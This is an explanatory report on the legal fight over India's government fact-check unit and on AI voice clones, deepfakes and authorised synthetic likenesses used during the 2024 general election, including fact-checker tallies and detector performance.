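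Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian who performs political satire, challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. The Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines filed their own petitions, and a broadcasters' association joined late. On 27 April 2023 the government promised the court that it would not designate the unit before 5 July. It extended that promise 11 times, according to *Editors Guild of India v Union of India* (2024), the Supreme Court order that later suspended the unit.

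### Whether intent mattered

Justices Gautam Patel and Neela Gokhale heard the case and reached opposite conclusions on 31 January 2024. Since October 2022 the entry had covered falsehoods that someone "knowingly and intentionally communicates", and much of their disagreement was over whether those words also governed the 2023 addition. If they did, the unit could act only against deliberate lies; otherwise it could also act against an honest mistake or a disputed statistic.

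The government was inconsistent about whether the clause required intent. In June 2023 it told the court that the clause concerned only deliberate falsehood, but its written submissions in September cited the PIB's definition of "fake", which covers errors spread "intentionally or unintentionally". Patel (2024), in *Kunal Kamra vs Union Of India*, concluded that intent was irrelevant. He reasoned that the word "or" separated the new clause from the old one, and that the addition would be pointless if both required intent, because the 2022 wording already covered deliberate falsehoods on every subject. The government never gave a good answer to the second argument.

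### The government's case

Tushar Mehta, the Solicitor General, argued that false claims about government business spread so fast that people act on them before any official announcement. He said the government was best placed to check these claims because it holds the relevant records. He also claimed that citizens have a constitutional right to accurate information, and that platforms had asked the government to step in.

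He described the clause as narrow and its penalty as mild. He said it covered only the business of government, not what individual politicians or officials said. A platform that kept a flagged post online would lose its automatic immunity, but if sued, it could still defend the post as true, and a court would decide. In the Supreme Court of India, he added that the blocking power in section 69A, which does not cover falsehood as such, was inadequate for dealing with fake news.

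This argument is strongest for simple facts, such as whether a ministry has changed a deadline or closed a scheme, because the government knows the answer and a fast correction helps the public. But the clause was not limited to such facts.

### The case against

The petitioners' main argument was about free speech, which Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution guarantees. Article 19(2) lists the permitted grounds for restricting it, and neither falsehood nor the public interest is among them. Patel accepted that a false story inciting communal violence might come under the public order ground, but the clause applied to falsehood in general. He said it could cover, for example, a foreign newspaper's figures on India's performance that the government disputes, or Covid-19 death counts that differ from official ones.

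Mehta replied that nobody had to delete anything. The petitioners called this an illusion of choice, because a platform gains almost nothing from any one post and will delete it rather than risk losing its immunity. Both sides cited the absence of any challenge to the amendment from a platform. Mehta took it to mean that the companies had no objection, and the petitioners that companies would rather remove content than fight. The petitioners' explanation is more convincing, because the speech at stake was users' speech, and the platforms had little reason to spend money defending it. Mehta also suggested that a platform could leave a post up with a disclaimer, but Patel pointed out that under the rule, platforms were "not to host" such content.

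The government again made two inconsistent arguments about vagueness. It claimed that the three key words could have "mathematical precision" and supplied ten pages of definitions. It also invoked the "elephant test", which is for things that are hard to describe but easy to recognise. "Misleading" was the weakest of the three words, since almost any critical account of a policy leaves something out.

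The equality argument under Article 14 was that the central government had given itself a protection nobody else had, even though state governments, the State Bank of India and private citizens also know their own affairs best. Patel saw no reason to protect the central government from deepfakes more than film actors or cricketers. The clause would not have helped the actor Rashmika Mandanna. The clause also treated the same article differently in print and online, which he held to breach both Article 14 and the right to practise a profession under Article 19(1)(g).

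The clause also made the government the judge of claims about itself. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024), a legal commentary on the split ruling, observed that the unit would probably consist entirely of government appointees. The Editors Guild had warned in 2023 that official fact-checking would make it "easier to muzzle the free press", according to the Reuters Institute article.

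Another, narrower objection was that MeitY had exceeded its powers, because ministers may make rules to carry out an Act but not to create new law. Blocking orders under section 69A come with safeguards, which Gokhale's own opinion in the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024) describes. A senior officer receives the request, a committee examines it, the department's secretary makes the final order, and a review committee that meets at least every two months can reverse it. The fact-check clause would have led to much the same result without any of these steps.

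### Gokhale's narrower reading

Gokhale upheld the clause only after narrowing it. Bawa (2026) notes in the court report *'Important Issue'* that Gokhale called the fear of a biased unit "unfounded" and found that the amendment carried no penalty for users. The Supreme Court of India summarised the safeguards in her judgment under four headings.

- A platform that receives the unit's finding need only add a disclaimer.
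- The clause applies only where there is actual malice, meaning that someone knew the item was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- It applies only on the grounds listed in Article 19(2).
- If a platform does block the item, the section 69A procedure applies.

With these limits, the clause would have been fairly harmless but of little use, since platforms could already add disclaimers and the 2022 wording already covered deliberate falsehood. The limits came from Mehta's submissions in court and were not in the text, and the petitioners objected that Gokhale had rewritten the rule. Gautam Bhatia, one of their lawyers, later argued that a promise to apply an unconstitutional law fairly does not make it constitutional.

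### One day in March

Because the judges had split, a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, had to decide. Mehta at first extended the government's promise until Chandurkar took up the case, and the petitioners asked for it to last until he had ruled. Chandurkar refused on 11 March 2024, accepting that they had an arguable case but noting that no unit yet existed. On 13 March the original bench of the Bombay High Court (2024) gave effect to his decision, and a week later the government gave the role to the PIB's existing unit.

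The change also affected AI companies. Five days earlier, MeitY's replacement advisory had told companies not to let people use their AI tools to share prohibited content, and Tripathy counted the unit's findings as part of the "misinformation" that the IT Rules prohibit.

In the Supreme Court on 21 March, Darius Khambata, for the petitioners, argued that voters needed a free flow of information before a general election. Shadan Farasat warned that the clause would leave the public with "a singularity of truth" during the campaign. Mehta answered that the process of naming the unit had begun much earlier, and that the Court did not need to step in because Chandurkar would start the final hearing on 15 April.

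Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud and two colleagues stayed the notification until the High Court had decided the case. They granted the stay because the challenge raised "serious constitutional questions" about free speech, and because the government's promise had kept the unit out of operation since April 2023. They gave no view on whether the clause was valid. The order did not rely on the election, although both of the petitioners' lawyers had raised it.

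### What the stay meant for the election

Chandurkar gave his opinion on 20 September, 108 days after the votes were counted, so the one binding power the government had prepared over false content was unavailable throughout the voting. Officials could still order platforms to remove unlawful material within 36 hours, and the PIB could publish corrections, but an official finding that a statement was false could not by itself remove a platform's safe harbour.

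The loss to election security was probably small. Mehta himself said the clause did not cover statements by individual politicians, so it would not have covered a cloned voice of an opposition leader insulting a caste group. It might have covered a fake recording of a minister announcing the end of a food subsidy. Even then, the unit's finding would not have helped WhatsApp find copies in encrypted chats. Patel had noted that nobody could remove every forwarded copy, and he thought this was why the rule required only "reasonable efforts".

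Letting the unit operate carried the larger risk. Jobs, prices, vaccines and welfare payments are government business, but they are also subjects an opposition campaigns on. An office of the incumbent government could have marked its critics' figures as misleading between one polling day and the next. It is unknown whether the unit would have done so, because it had these powers for only a day. But the examples of PIB corrections that the government gave the Bombay court covered elections, the police and defence, which suggests that it did not interpret government business narrowly.

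### The third judge's decision

Chandurkar agreed with Patel. The final judgment, also published as the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), reproduces Chandurkar's conclusions and records that the first two judges had disagreed on every aspect of the case.

| Question | Patel | Gokhale | Chandurkar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clause breach free speech, Article 19(1)(a)? | Yes | No | Yes |
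| Does it breach equality, Article 14? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it breach the right to practise a profession, Article 19(1)(g)? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did MeitY exceed its powers under the IT Act? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the clause require intent? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it too vague to stand? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can a narrower reading save it? | No | Yes | No |

Each of the first four findings would have been enough to defeat the amendment, so the government would have to overturn all of them on appeal. Chandurkar also held that the clause failed the test of proportionality. The government had claimed to be using the least restrictive means, but according to LiveLaw, a legal news site, he held that this claim failed once the clause could not be read narrowly. He did not list a separate finding that the government was judge in its own cause. Gupta (2024) treats that point as part of the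 equality question in *Judgment Matrix*, a comparison of the three opinions.

On 26 September a two-judge bench declared the amendment unconstitutional by majority. Patel had left the court by then. Gokhale, who had voted to uphold the clause, sat on the bench and signed the judgment striking it down.

### The appeal and what took the unit's place

The government appealed to the Supreme Court. Agrawal (2025) reported in *No protection for misinfo* that the government asked for an immediate stay of the judgment and again said the clause covered only "intentional misinformation", the reading that two of the three judges had rejected.

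The Supreme Court first took up the appeal on 10 March 2026. Chief Justice Surya Kant said the issue was of "paramount importance" and that social media needed clear guidelines, Bawa reported, but he refused the stay. At the same hearing the government said it would recognise false content because "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire. Patel had dismissed this argument, the elephant test, two years earlier. The court gave Kamra and the other respondents four weeks to reply, according to the Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the amendment remains void and the government cannot revive the unit's legal powers unless it wins the appeal.

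The PIB's fact-checkers have gone back to publishing non-binding corrections. A Delhi High Court order (2026) mentions one from 10 June 2026, about social media claims concerning a minister's visit. To get content removed, the government relies on direct orders to platforms, many sent through an online portal called Sahyog. Arvind Datar, a lawyer for the respondents, told the Supreme Court in March that newer IT Rules had made the fact-check unit redundant.

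Like the fact-check unit, takedown orders face the objection that a person can lose a post without a hearing. The rules do not require anyone to inform the user, but in October 2026 a High Court held that natural justice requires it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Kamra has also challenged the Sahyog portal. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned his case without setting a date for the next hearing, Benwal (2026) reported in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*.

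## April to June 2024: deceptive videos and voice clones in the campaign

With the government's fact-check unit suspended, exposing false campaign clips fell mainly to independent fact-checkers such as BOOM, Alt News and Logically Facts. They found AI in a small share of the clips they examined, usually as a cloned voice over genuine footage. Police in Delhi, Maharashtra and Assam opened cases over a clip of a speech by Home Minister Amit Shah that had been doctored without AI.

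### Two film stars and a party slogan

On 12 April, a week before voting began, the Chandigarh branch of the Youth Congress posted a video of the film star Aamir Khan on Facebook, according to the fact-checking site Newschecker. Khan seemed to tell viewers in Hindi that every Indian should have at least 1.5 million rupees, ask them where their money had gone, and warn them against people who make empty promises. The clip ended with an appeal to vote for Congress, the main opposition party. The sum refers to a pledge many people attribute to Modi's 2014 campaign, though BOOM found in 2019 that he had never directly made it.

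Hazel Gandhi (2024), in *Congress Functionaries Share AI Voice Clone Of Aamir Khan Targeting PM Modi*, traced the video's footage to a 2014 promotional clip for Khan's television programme. In that clip he says that every Indian is entitled to 10 million rupees, and he mentions no party. Two detectors, Itisaar from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur and a tool from the company Contrails AI, classed the voice in the video as a clone. Newschecker (2024) reported that Hany Farid's forensics team at Berkeley agreed after separating the speech from the music, and that the team thought the maker had swapped the soundtrack without trying to match the lips. Alt News found a second Khan clip that also combined footage from the programme with a false voice.

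A 41-second video of another star, Ranveer Singh, appeared within days. In it, a cloned voice attacked Modi over unemployment and inflation, although Singh had praised Modi in the real interview, according to Index on Censorship. Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson with 16,000 followers on X, shared the video on 17 April. *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India*, a Reuters report by Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya, put her post at 438,000 views by the afternoon of 20 April and the two actors' clips together at more than half a million.

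X had marked Paul's post as manipulated media. She told Reuters that she knew about the label but did not want to delete the post, because she had thought the man was a lookalike and admired the creativity. The post disappeared hours after Reuters contacted the head of the party's social media team. Facebook removed the copies that Reuters reported to it, but at least 14 were still visible on X the day after the first phase of voting. Khan's team complained to the Mumbai police. Reuters could not establish who had made either video. In *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*, Gupta and Mathews (2024) wrote that they had seen no official update on the actors' complaints by September.

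### Politicians' cloned voices

Rahul Gandhi, the most prominent Congress leader, read a short oath in English when he filed his nomination papers in Wayanad, Kerala, on 3 April. Ten days later BOOM examined a version of the footage in which he seemed to speak in Hindi and resign from the party. The cloned voice said he was tired of being a Hindu for the sake of elections and was leaving for Italy. One X user who posted it admitted not knowing whether it was real. Hazel Gandhi (2024), in *AI Voice Clone Video Of Rahul Gandhi's Resignation Viral Online*, searched for matching images and found The Hindu's post of the same scene, then the party's own recording with the original sound.

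This clip could only help Gandhi's opponents. On 28 April, Chowdhury (2024) reported in *Viral Audio Clip Of Rahul Gandhi Swearing In As PM Is AI-Generated* that Congress supporters were sharing a clip of their own, in which Gandhi's cloned voice takes the prime minister's oath over music and shots of Delhi's Red Fort. Gupta and Mathews say it was designed to make voters think he had already won. This is doubtful, because the caption promised that the day would come on 4 June, when officials were due to count the votes. The clip seems more like a supporter's fantasy, although someone who received only the audio could have been misled.

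In the third case, a published correction did not stop a deceptive video from circulating again. In the video, which BOOM found on X and Facebook, Kamal Nath, a former Congress chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, seemed to promise a group of Muslim voters land for a mosque and a reconsideration of Article 370, the constitutional provision that gave Jammu and Kashmir special status until 2019. The footage came from November 2018, when he had asked Muslim voters for support and warned them about a Hindu nationalist organisation. BOOM had already debunked the clip in November 2023, a week before a state election. Niranjankumar (2024) reported in *Video Of Kamal Nath Doctored With AI Voice To Make False Claim* that it was back on X on 20 April 2024, with a caption urging Congress members to keep it away from the BJP.

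Researchers at the University at Buffalo told BOOM that cloned voices from that state campaign shared many statistical similarities with speech from ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator. ElevenLabs later banned several users after India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit reported them. The unit, which runs a WhatsApp tipline where the public can send suspicious audio and video, described the bans in ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections* (2024).

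In Delhi, which voted on 25 May, at least three voice clones circulated in the last days of campaigning. Two were fake opinion-poll reports in the voices of Hindi news anchors that showed an Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) candidate ahead in West Delhi. Rebelo (2024) reported in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* that a Facebook page paid about 4,500 to 5,000 rupees ($55 to $60) to promote each one. The third was a "leaked" phone call between the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee and Swati Maliwal, an AAP member of parliament who had accused an aide of the party's leader, Arvind Kejriwal, of assaulting her. The cloned Maliwal described the assault and asked Rathee not to make a video about it. One post of the call had 91,600 views on X, and Rebelo saw no corrective user notes beneath the copies. The fake call damaged Rathee and Kejriwal, both critics of the BJP.

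### How someone edited Amit Shah's speech

On 23 April 2023, before a state election, Shah spoke in Chevella, Telangana, about reservation, India's system of quotas in education and public jobs for Scheduled Castes (SC), Scheduled Tribes (ST) and Other Backward Classes (OBC). Telangana also has a 4% quota for Muslims. Shah promised that a BJP government would "abolish the unconstitutional Muslim reservation" and said this right belonged to the state's SC, ST and OBC groups.

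A year later, during the general election, someone edited the recording so that Shah seemed to promise to end the "unconstitutional reservation for SC, ST and OBC". BOOM (2024) compared the two versions and found that the editor had used only Shah's own recorded words, replacing his reference to Muslims with "SC-ST and OBC" from the next part of the speech.

The clip of Shah was damaging because Congress was telling voters that the BJP would scrap caste quotas if it won more than 400 seats, and Shah had recently denied this. Congress's Telangana branch had shared the clip by 27 April, between the second and third phases of voting. The Jharkhand branch captioned it as Shah's election speech, and a user sent it to BOOM's WhatsApp helpline. Alt News noticed the logo of V6 News, a Telugu broadcaster, in the picture and found the full speech on the broadcaster's YouTube channel. Police arrested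 people over the video within days.

Amit Malviya, the BJP's social media head, at first accurately called the clip an "edited video" on 27 April and posted the original, according to Abhishek Yadav's *Fake Video Of Amit Shah On 'Abolishing Caste-Based Reservation' Goes Viral* (2024). But the party and several large news organisations also called it a deepfake, Logically Facts (2024) found. On 6 May the news agency PTI listed it among recent "deepfake videos", beside those of Khan and Singh, as did Inc42's *ECI Directs Political Parties To Remove Fake Content From Social Media*. The error then entered the research record when the OECD logged the case as an AI incident. Its entry, *Jharkhand Congress Account Withheld Over Amit Shah Deepfake Video* (2024), explains that the word "deepfake" in the headlines implied the use of AI. Counts of deepfakes based on press reports or that log will therefore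 include this clip.

### Why the distinction matters

The prohibited list in the IT Rules and the offence of forgery to harm a reputation both cover false content however it was made, so labelling a clip a deepfake makes limited difference to the police. The label matters more under the impersonation rules. A cloned Aamir Khan is plainly an impersonation, so his complaint started the 24-hour limit. Shah's clip contained only Shah, so a platform could argue that nobody had impersonated him, and he would then have to rely on the 72-hour limit for falsehoods or obtain an official order.

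Rules that apply only to AI-generated media do not cover a clip like Shah's. No AI company's tools generated it, so no AI company could have added a watermark or identifier to it or closed its maker's account. Meta's policy on manipulated media had covered only videos in which AI made people appear to say things they had not said, and its Oversight Board criticised this as too narrow. Meta extended its labels to other altered media before voting began, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

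The two kinds of clip also need different detection methods. Shah's audio was genuine, so even a perfect voice detector would not have flagged it; the original recording exposed the clip. For a clone like Kamal Nath's, finding the source footage is not enough. As BOOM noted of the 2023 clips, an image search shows that the video is real and old but not that someone has replaced the sound. The Maliwal call had no footage to search for, so BOOM relied on Itisaar and Contrails.

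### The tallies

Three counts cover most of the campaign. In *2024 Elections Report*, Jacob (2024) classified BOOM's own election fact-checks, and Logically Facts did the same with its own. Syed Nazakat, who coordinated Project Shakti, gave a percentage in an interview with Nyariki for the journalism institute Poynter. Shakti was a Google-funded collaboration in which fact-checkers pooled their work and about 50 newsrooms translated and republished it.

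| Source | Period in 2024 | Fact-checks | AI items | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logically Facts | 1 February to 4 June | 224 | 8 | 3.6% |
| Jacob, for BOOM | 1 March to 31 May | 258 | 12 | 4.7% |
| Nyariki, for Shakti | Three months around the election | More than 6,600 | Not given | 2% |

BOOM classed nine of its 12 items as voice clones and three as deepfakes. One of the deepfakes appeared to show Asaduddin Owaisi, who leads a party with a largely Muslim base, reciting a Hindu hymn. In the real speech he was talking about beef exports. Old or unrelated footage accounted for 111 items in BOOM's tally and 97 in Logically Facts' tally, 43% of the total in each. BOOM classed another 53 items as cropped, morphed or otherwise manipulated.

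The Shakti figure is the most quoted and the least informative. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024), written with Nazakat's company DataLEADS, repeats it, as do Gupta and Mathews, but neither gives the number of AI items. If the 2% applies to all 6,600 fact-checks, that is about 130, far more than BOOM or Logically Facts found. The pool may have included several fact-checks of the same clip, from different organisations or in different languages. The pool also overlaps with BOOM's tally, because BOOM was a Shakti partner. The Quint's *Fact-Checking Election Misinformation & the 'Shakti' of Collaboration* puts that site's own contribution at just over 300.

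The Deepfakes Analysis Unit and BOOM also categorised the clips differently. The unit used "cheapfake" for some videos that combined real pictures with an AI voice, which would cover the Aamir Khan clip. BOOM listed voice clones separately from deepfakes but counted both as AI. The unit reported few deepfakes and many synthetic soundtracks, which fits BOOM's count of three deepfakes and nine voice clones, but a reader who saw only the unit's headline finding could conclude that the campaign involved little AI.

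### Why the tallies cannot measure exposure

A tally of fact-checks gives each one equal weight, however many people saw the clip. Paul's post of the Ranveer Singh video had 438,000 views, while a misleading video of the Congress president, Mallikarjun Kharge, had 43,000 on X when the Thomson Reuters Foundation checked. These two figures do not show that AI clips spread further, because journalists chose the posts and views on X exclude WhatsApp.

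The tallies also depend on which claims editors choose to check. Logically Facts warned that its editorial criteria might distort the picture, and it left out fact-checks on two state elections held at the same time. Modi was the leader most often targeted by false claims in its tally, with 38 items to Rahul Gandhi's 26, while Gandhi came first in BOOM's tally with 18 and Modi second with 17. BOOM worked in English, Hindi and Bangla, and just over half of the claims it checked came from verified accounts, so a rumour shared privately in Tamil was unlikely to be included.

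Counts of fact-checks could overstate or understate the amount of AI content. Fact-checkers expected deepfakes and had new tools and a dedicated tipline for finding them, which would raise the count. But they can publish only what they can prove, and it is easier to prove that footage is old than that a noisy recording is synthetic, which would lower the count. Measuring exposure requires a sample of what people actually received. A study of WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh attempted this and also found very little AI content.

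### Few fakes, or a few that mattered

Pratik Sinha of Alt News told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that he had hardly seen any deepfake videos spreading misinformation, and that platforms had spent money on the wrong problem. He thought voters recognised an AI-generated video of a dead leader as propaganda but were more likely to believe a real clip with a false caption. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at IIT Jodhpur developed the deepfake detector Itisaar, told Rebelo that he had expected 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes over three months but had processed 800 to 1,000.

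Vatsa attributed the shortage of polished lip-synced video to language, because most research had concentrated on English and few groups could afford to train good models for Hindi or other Indian languages. The Forum on Information and Democracy agrees, and describes India's diversity as a natural barrier. This accounts for the shortage of video, but it fits voice clones less well, because most of those that fact-checkers caught spoke Hindi. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes synthetic media in Rajasthan, told Rebelo that cloning ten voices cost less than five dollars. Any language barrier was lower for audio, and it has probably fallen since.

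The opposing view is that a total is a poor measure of harm. Vatsa compared deepfakes to a cricket bowler, who needs only one good ball out of six to take a wicket, but he added that India had not yet seen such a ball. Better evidence of harm comes from genuine recordings that politicians dismissed as fake. When a video showed Dinesh Yadav, a BJP leader, blaming unemployment on population growth, he and other party leaders called it a deepfake. Logically Facts examined the original footage and found no manipulation. Gupta and Mathews write that an AI maker also reported refusing requests from politicians for fake videos of their own candidates, which were meant to make real damaging footage easier to deny.

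The same maker received requests to put opponents' faces on explicit images. Gupta and Mathews add that such material had already targeted women journalists in India. It is unclear how much of it circulated during the campaign, and fact-check tallies would probably miss it because victims have good reasons not to send the images to a public tipline. The Maliwal call was not explicit, but it attributed invented statements about an alleged assault to the woman who had reported it.

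The evidence fits both views. AI accounted for a small part of the false content that fact-checkers caught, but it still gave politicians a new excuse. The Shah video was more serious than most of the clones, which supports Sinha, but it was falsely labelled, which supports his critics.

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these clips changed votes. Rebelo concluded at the end of May that this would need a longer study. In November, Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon (2024) wrote in *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections*, which relied on interviews and published sources, that definitive conclusions were still emerging. The effect of the Shah clip would be hard to isolate because Congress was making the same allegation about quotas in its speeches. Even a survey that found worried voters could not easily show whether the forged sentence or the wider campaign had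 worried them.

### Detection tools in 2024

Audio detectors look for statistical traces that a voice generator leaves in the sound. Compression and background noise can remove or hide these traces, and campaign clips usually had both. Contrails described the prime minister's oath as a very cheap clone mixed with loud music. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit found that detectors often performed poorly on such mixtures, so it sent a file to outside experts only when at least three tools indicated AI. Tools could also give different results for the same clip. The Quint reported that one detector gave a 58% likelihood that the audio of Rahul Gandhi's false resignation was AI-made, while another gave 96% confidence. *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity* (Ranka, Surana and colleagues, 2024) lists low quality, rotation and compression among the things that weaken video detectors.

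Tests on audio that circulated in 2024 confirm this. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) summarises a benchmark in which open-source detectors' scores for telling fakes from genuine speech fell by about 48%, and the best of eight commercial products was right 89% of the time.

If 20 of every 1,000 clips sent to a detection tool were fake, and the tool misjudged 11% of both fake and genuine clips, it would catch about 18 fakes and wrongly flag about 108 genuine recordings. Roughly six out of seven alarms would be false. A fact-checker can investigate each alarm, but a platform that removed flagged clips automatically would take down the genuine recordings too.

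Fake speech was even harder to detect in Indian languages. Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* that two widely used detectors had equal error rates below 1% on a standard, mainly English test and above 50% in most of the Indian languages tested. The equal error rate is the error at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech, and 50% is no better than chance. One cause was the training data. Kumar, Verma and More (2025) found in *IndieFake Dataset* that South Asian speakers were largely missing from the existing collections. Their own collection has 27 hours of real and fake speech from 50 Indians, but all of it is in English.

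### Detection tools in 2026

Rai and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify fakes from voice generators that were not in its training data. They trained a small classifier on genuine Indian speech and on fakes from one to four generators, keeping the total number of fakes about the same, then tested it on clips from two others. It caught as few as 8% of the new fakes when trained on one generator, and 51% when trained on all four. It correctly identified about 99% of genuine recordings, so it usually erred by classifying fakes as real. The choice of generator also mattered. Training was most effective with the generator whose output was closest to the unseen fakes, and least effective with the one that sounded most like natural speech.

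Larger systems now do far better. Selvarajan and colleagues at the company Neural Defend report that its detector missed 17 of 741,594 fake clips in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. Compression has also become less of an obstacle. In a separate test on mostly unfamiliar generators, the system was 99.96% accurate on audio compressed with the format WhatsApp uses, and 99.69% accurate on files compressed twice, as happens when people share a clip across platforms.

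The Indian-language test contained no genuine recordings, however, so it could not measure how often the detector would mistake a real speaker for a fake. A program that labelled every file fake would have caught all 741,594. That error rate is what matters in cases like Dinesh Yadav's, where a politician needs only one wrong result to call a genuine recording a deepfake.

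## AI likenesses and voice clones that the parties made themselves

The largest organised use of synthetic media in the campaign was by parties and candidates, who paid small firms to make AI copies of their own leaders, living and dead, and sent the copies to voters by video, WhatsApp and phone. Fact-checkers' tallies leave these copies out because they involved no false claims about opponents. The copies are made with the same software as deepfakes, but they are authorised likenesses if the person shown has consented or, where that person is dead, if the family or party has.

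### Leaders who could not appear in person

M. Karunanidhi, five times chief minister of Tamil Nadu and leader of the DMK, died in 2018. On 21 January 2024 the party showed a three-minute AI-generated video of him to a crowd of 500,000 at its youth conference in Salem. In the video, his likeness criticised ten years of BJP rule and called for stronger states' rights. Two days later his likeness appeared at a book launch in an eight-minute video that praised his son M.K. Stalin, the state's current chief minister.

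The Chennai firm Muonium made the book-launch video, according to Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024), while a DMK spokesperson credited the conference video to the party's own digital media wing. Muonium's founder, Senthil Nayagam, trained a speech model on public recordings and recreated Karunanidhi as he was in the 1990s, before age coarsened his voice. Local party members supplied the script and party officials vetted it. The voice was convincing, though the lips did not quite match the words. Both videos carried an AI label. In The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024), Nayagam presented the technique as a cheaper draw than rallies, asking how many times a party could stage a laser or drone show.

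The AIADMK, the DMK's main rival in the state, did the same in February, posting a minute of audio on X in which its former leader J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016, asked people to support her successor. In neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, a video showed Y.S. Rajasekhara Reddy, a chief minister who died in 2009, endorsing his son Jagan Mohan Reddy, who then held the same office. Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* reports that The Indian Deepfaker, a Rajasthan business, made the clip and that it spread widely on WhatsApp although nobody had posted it officially. Index on Censorship describes a similar endorsement of Vijay Vasanth by his late father, the member of parliament H. Vasanthakumar.

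Parties also used AI to imitate living leaders who could not campaign. The Communist Party of India (Marxist) used it to let its ailing former chief minister Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee address voters in West Bengal. While Arvind Kejriwal of the AAP was in police custody after his arrest in March, party workers released two messages in his cloned voice, labelled as AI-generated. Kejriwal's case is the easiest to defend, since he was alive to approve the words and listeners knew the voice was cloned.

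### Modi in nine languages

The BJP used AI to overcome language barriers before its rivals did. In 2020, according to Outlook India's *The Rise of AI Deception in Elections*, it sent about 5,800 WhatsApp groups lip-synced videos of its Delhi leader, Manoj Tiwari, speaking English and Haryanvi. Many recipients did not realise that he was not fluent in either language. Critics objected mainly because the videos were not labelled.

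Modi's live translation was more open. In December 2023 he asked a largely Tamil audience in Varanasi to put on earphones, and government-developed software called Bhashini translated his Hindi into Tamil with a lag of a couple of seconds. In live translation of this kind, one program normally converts the speech to text, a second translates the text and a third reads the translation aloud. If the first program gets a word wrong, the listener hears a mistranslation with no sign of the error.

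Since 2022, the BJP has also offered recorded speeches with AI voiceovers through the NaMo app, named after Modi. The voiceovers are in Telugu, Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada, Odia, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Unlike someone listening to a translation through an earphone, someone who receives a dubbed clip on WhatsApp may not know that the speech has been translated, and the clip may contain no sign of it.

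Private firms copied Modi too. In September 2023 Nayagam demonstrated his product by posting on X four minutes of Modi's monthly radio programme, with the voice cloned in eight languages. Modi does not appear to have commissioned the clip. Nayagam told Al Jazeera that politicians' interest in his services grew sharply afterwards.

### One personalised call, step by step

The average constituency had about 1.8 million voters in 2024, too many for any candidate to meet. A campaign could instead use a voice clone to phone voters and greet each one by name in the candidate's voice.

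1. **Recording.** The candidate supplies clean speech, or the firm collects it from old interviews. Muonium worked from 20 minutes of speech and a few photographs, according to Countercurrents' *Electoral Disinformation Thrives in an Unregulated AI Landscape* (2025).
2. **Cloning.** The firm adapts a voice model to the sample. In 2024 the language mattered a good deal. The Secretariat's *In Elections 2024, Don't Believe Everything You See ... It's AI, Stupid!* reports that ElevenLabs could copy an English voice from three seconds of audio, while Telugu or Tamil took much longer.
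3. **The voter list.** The campaign needs a name, a phone number and a preferred language for each person. The published electoral roll has names, ages and house numbers but no phone numbers, so these must come from somewhere else, usually the party's own database.
4. **The script.** Someone writes one message with a gap for the name, and perhaps others for the village or a local issue. The software then generates a separate recording for each voter.
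5. **Dialling.** A computer places the calls and plays the right file when someone answers. A thousand phone lines running ten hours a day could make 1.8 million one-minute calls in three days, fast enough to fit between two polling phases.
6. **Payment.** At two rupees a call, the whole constituency costs about 3.6 million rupees ($43,000). That is 38% of the roughly $113,000 that a candidate in a large state may legally spend. Human callers at four rupees each would take up 76%.

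The more ambitious two-way call uses software to transcribe the voter's reply, a language model to write an answer, and the cloned voice to speak it. Outlook India reports that Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs The Indian Deepfaker and the related firm Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, had reduced the delay to about 300 milliseconds but had deployed the system only as a test in one small block of Rajasthan. Shukla (2024) heard a sample and wrote in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* as if such calls were already common. Most AI calls to voters in 2024 were probably one-way recordings with a name inserted.

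### Prices, volumes and a figure of 50 million

Nearly all the available prices come from people who sold the service or bought it.

| Seller or buyer | What the money bought | Cost per call or person |
|---|---|---|
| iToConnect | AI calls in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh | 0.5 rupees |
| Shakti Singh Rathore, BJP, Ajmer | Videos and calls to 1.2 million people for $24,000 | About 1.7 rupees |
| Sumit Savara, consultant | Personalised calls in batches of 10,000 | About 2 rupees |
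| The Indian Deepfaker | Two-way calls | 2 rupees a minute |
| Jadoun's estimate | About 500,000 calls and messages for under $60,000 | Up to 10 rupees |

The highest price is 20 times the lowest, partly because a video with matched lips takes more computing than a short recording. Even the highest price is low compared with the cost of a rally. Dhanuraj and colleagues compare Jadoun's estimate with the cost of a two-day event with Rahul Gandhi in 2018, for which Congress workers paid about $1.2 million.

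The most quoted figure is 50 million AI calls in the two months before voting began in April. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that figure and says AI calls were eight times cheaper than human call centres. Outlook India's more recent article, *Manufacturing Reality*, repeats both claims from GNET's paper. Both claims come from a WIRED report, so the repetitions are not separate evidence. The cost ratio also exactly matches the pitch of one company, iToConnect, which compared its 0.5 rupees with four rupees for a human caller.

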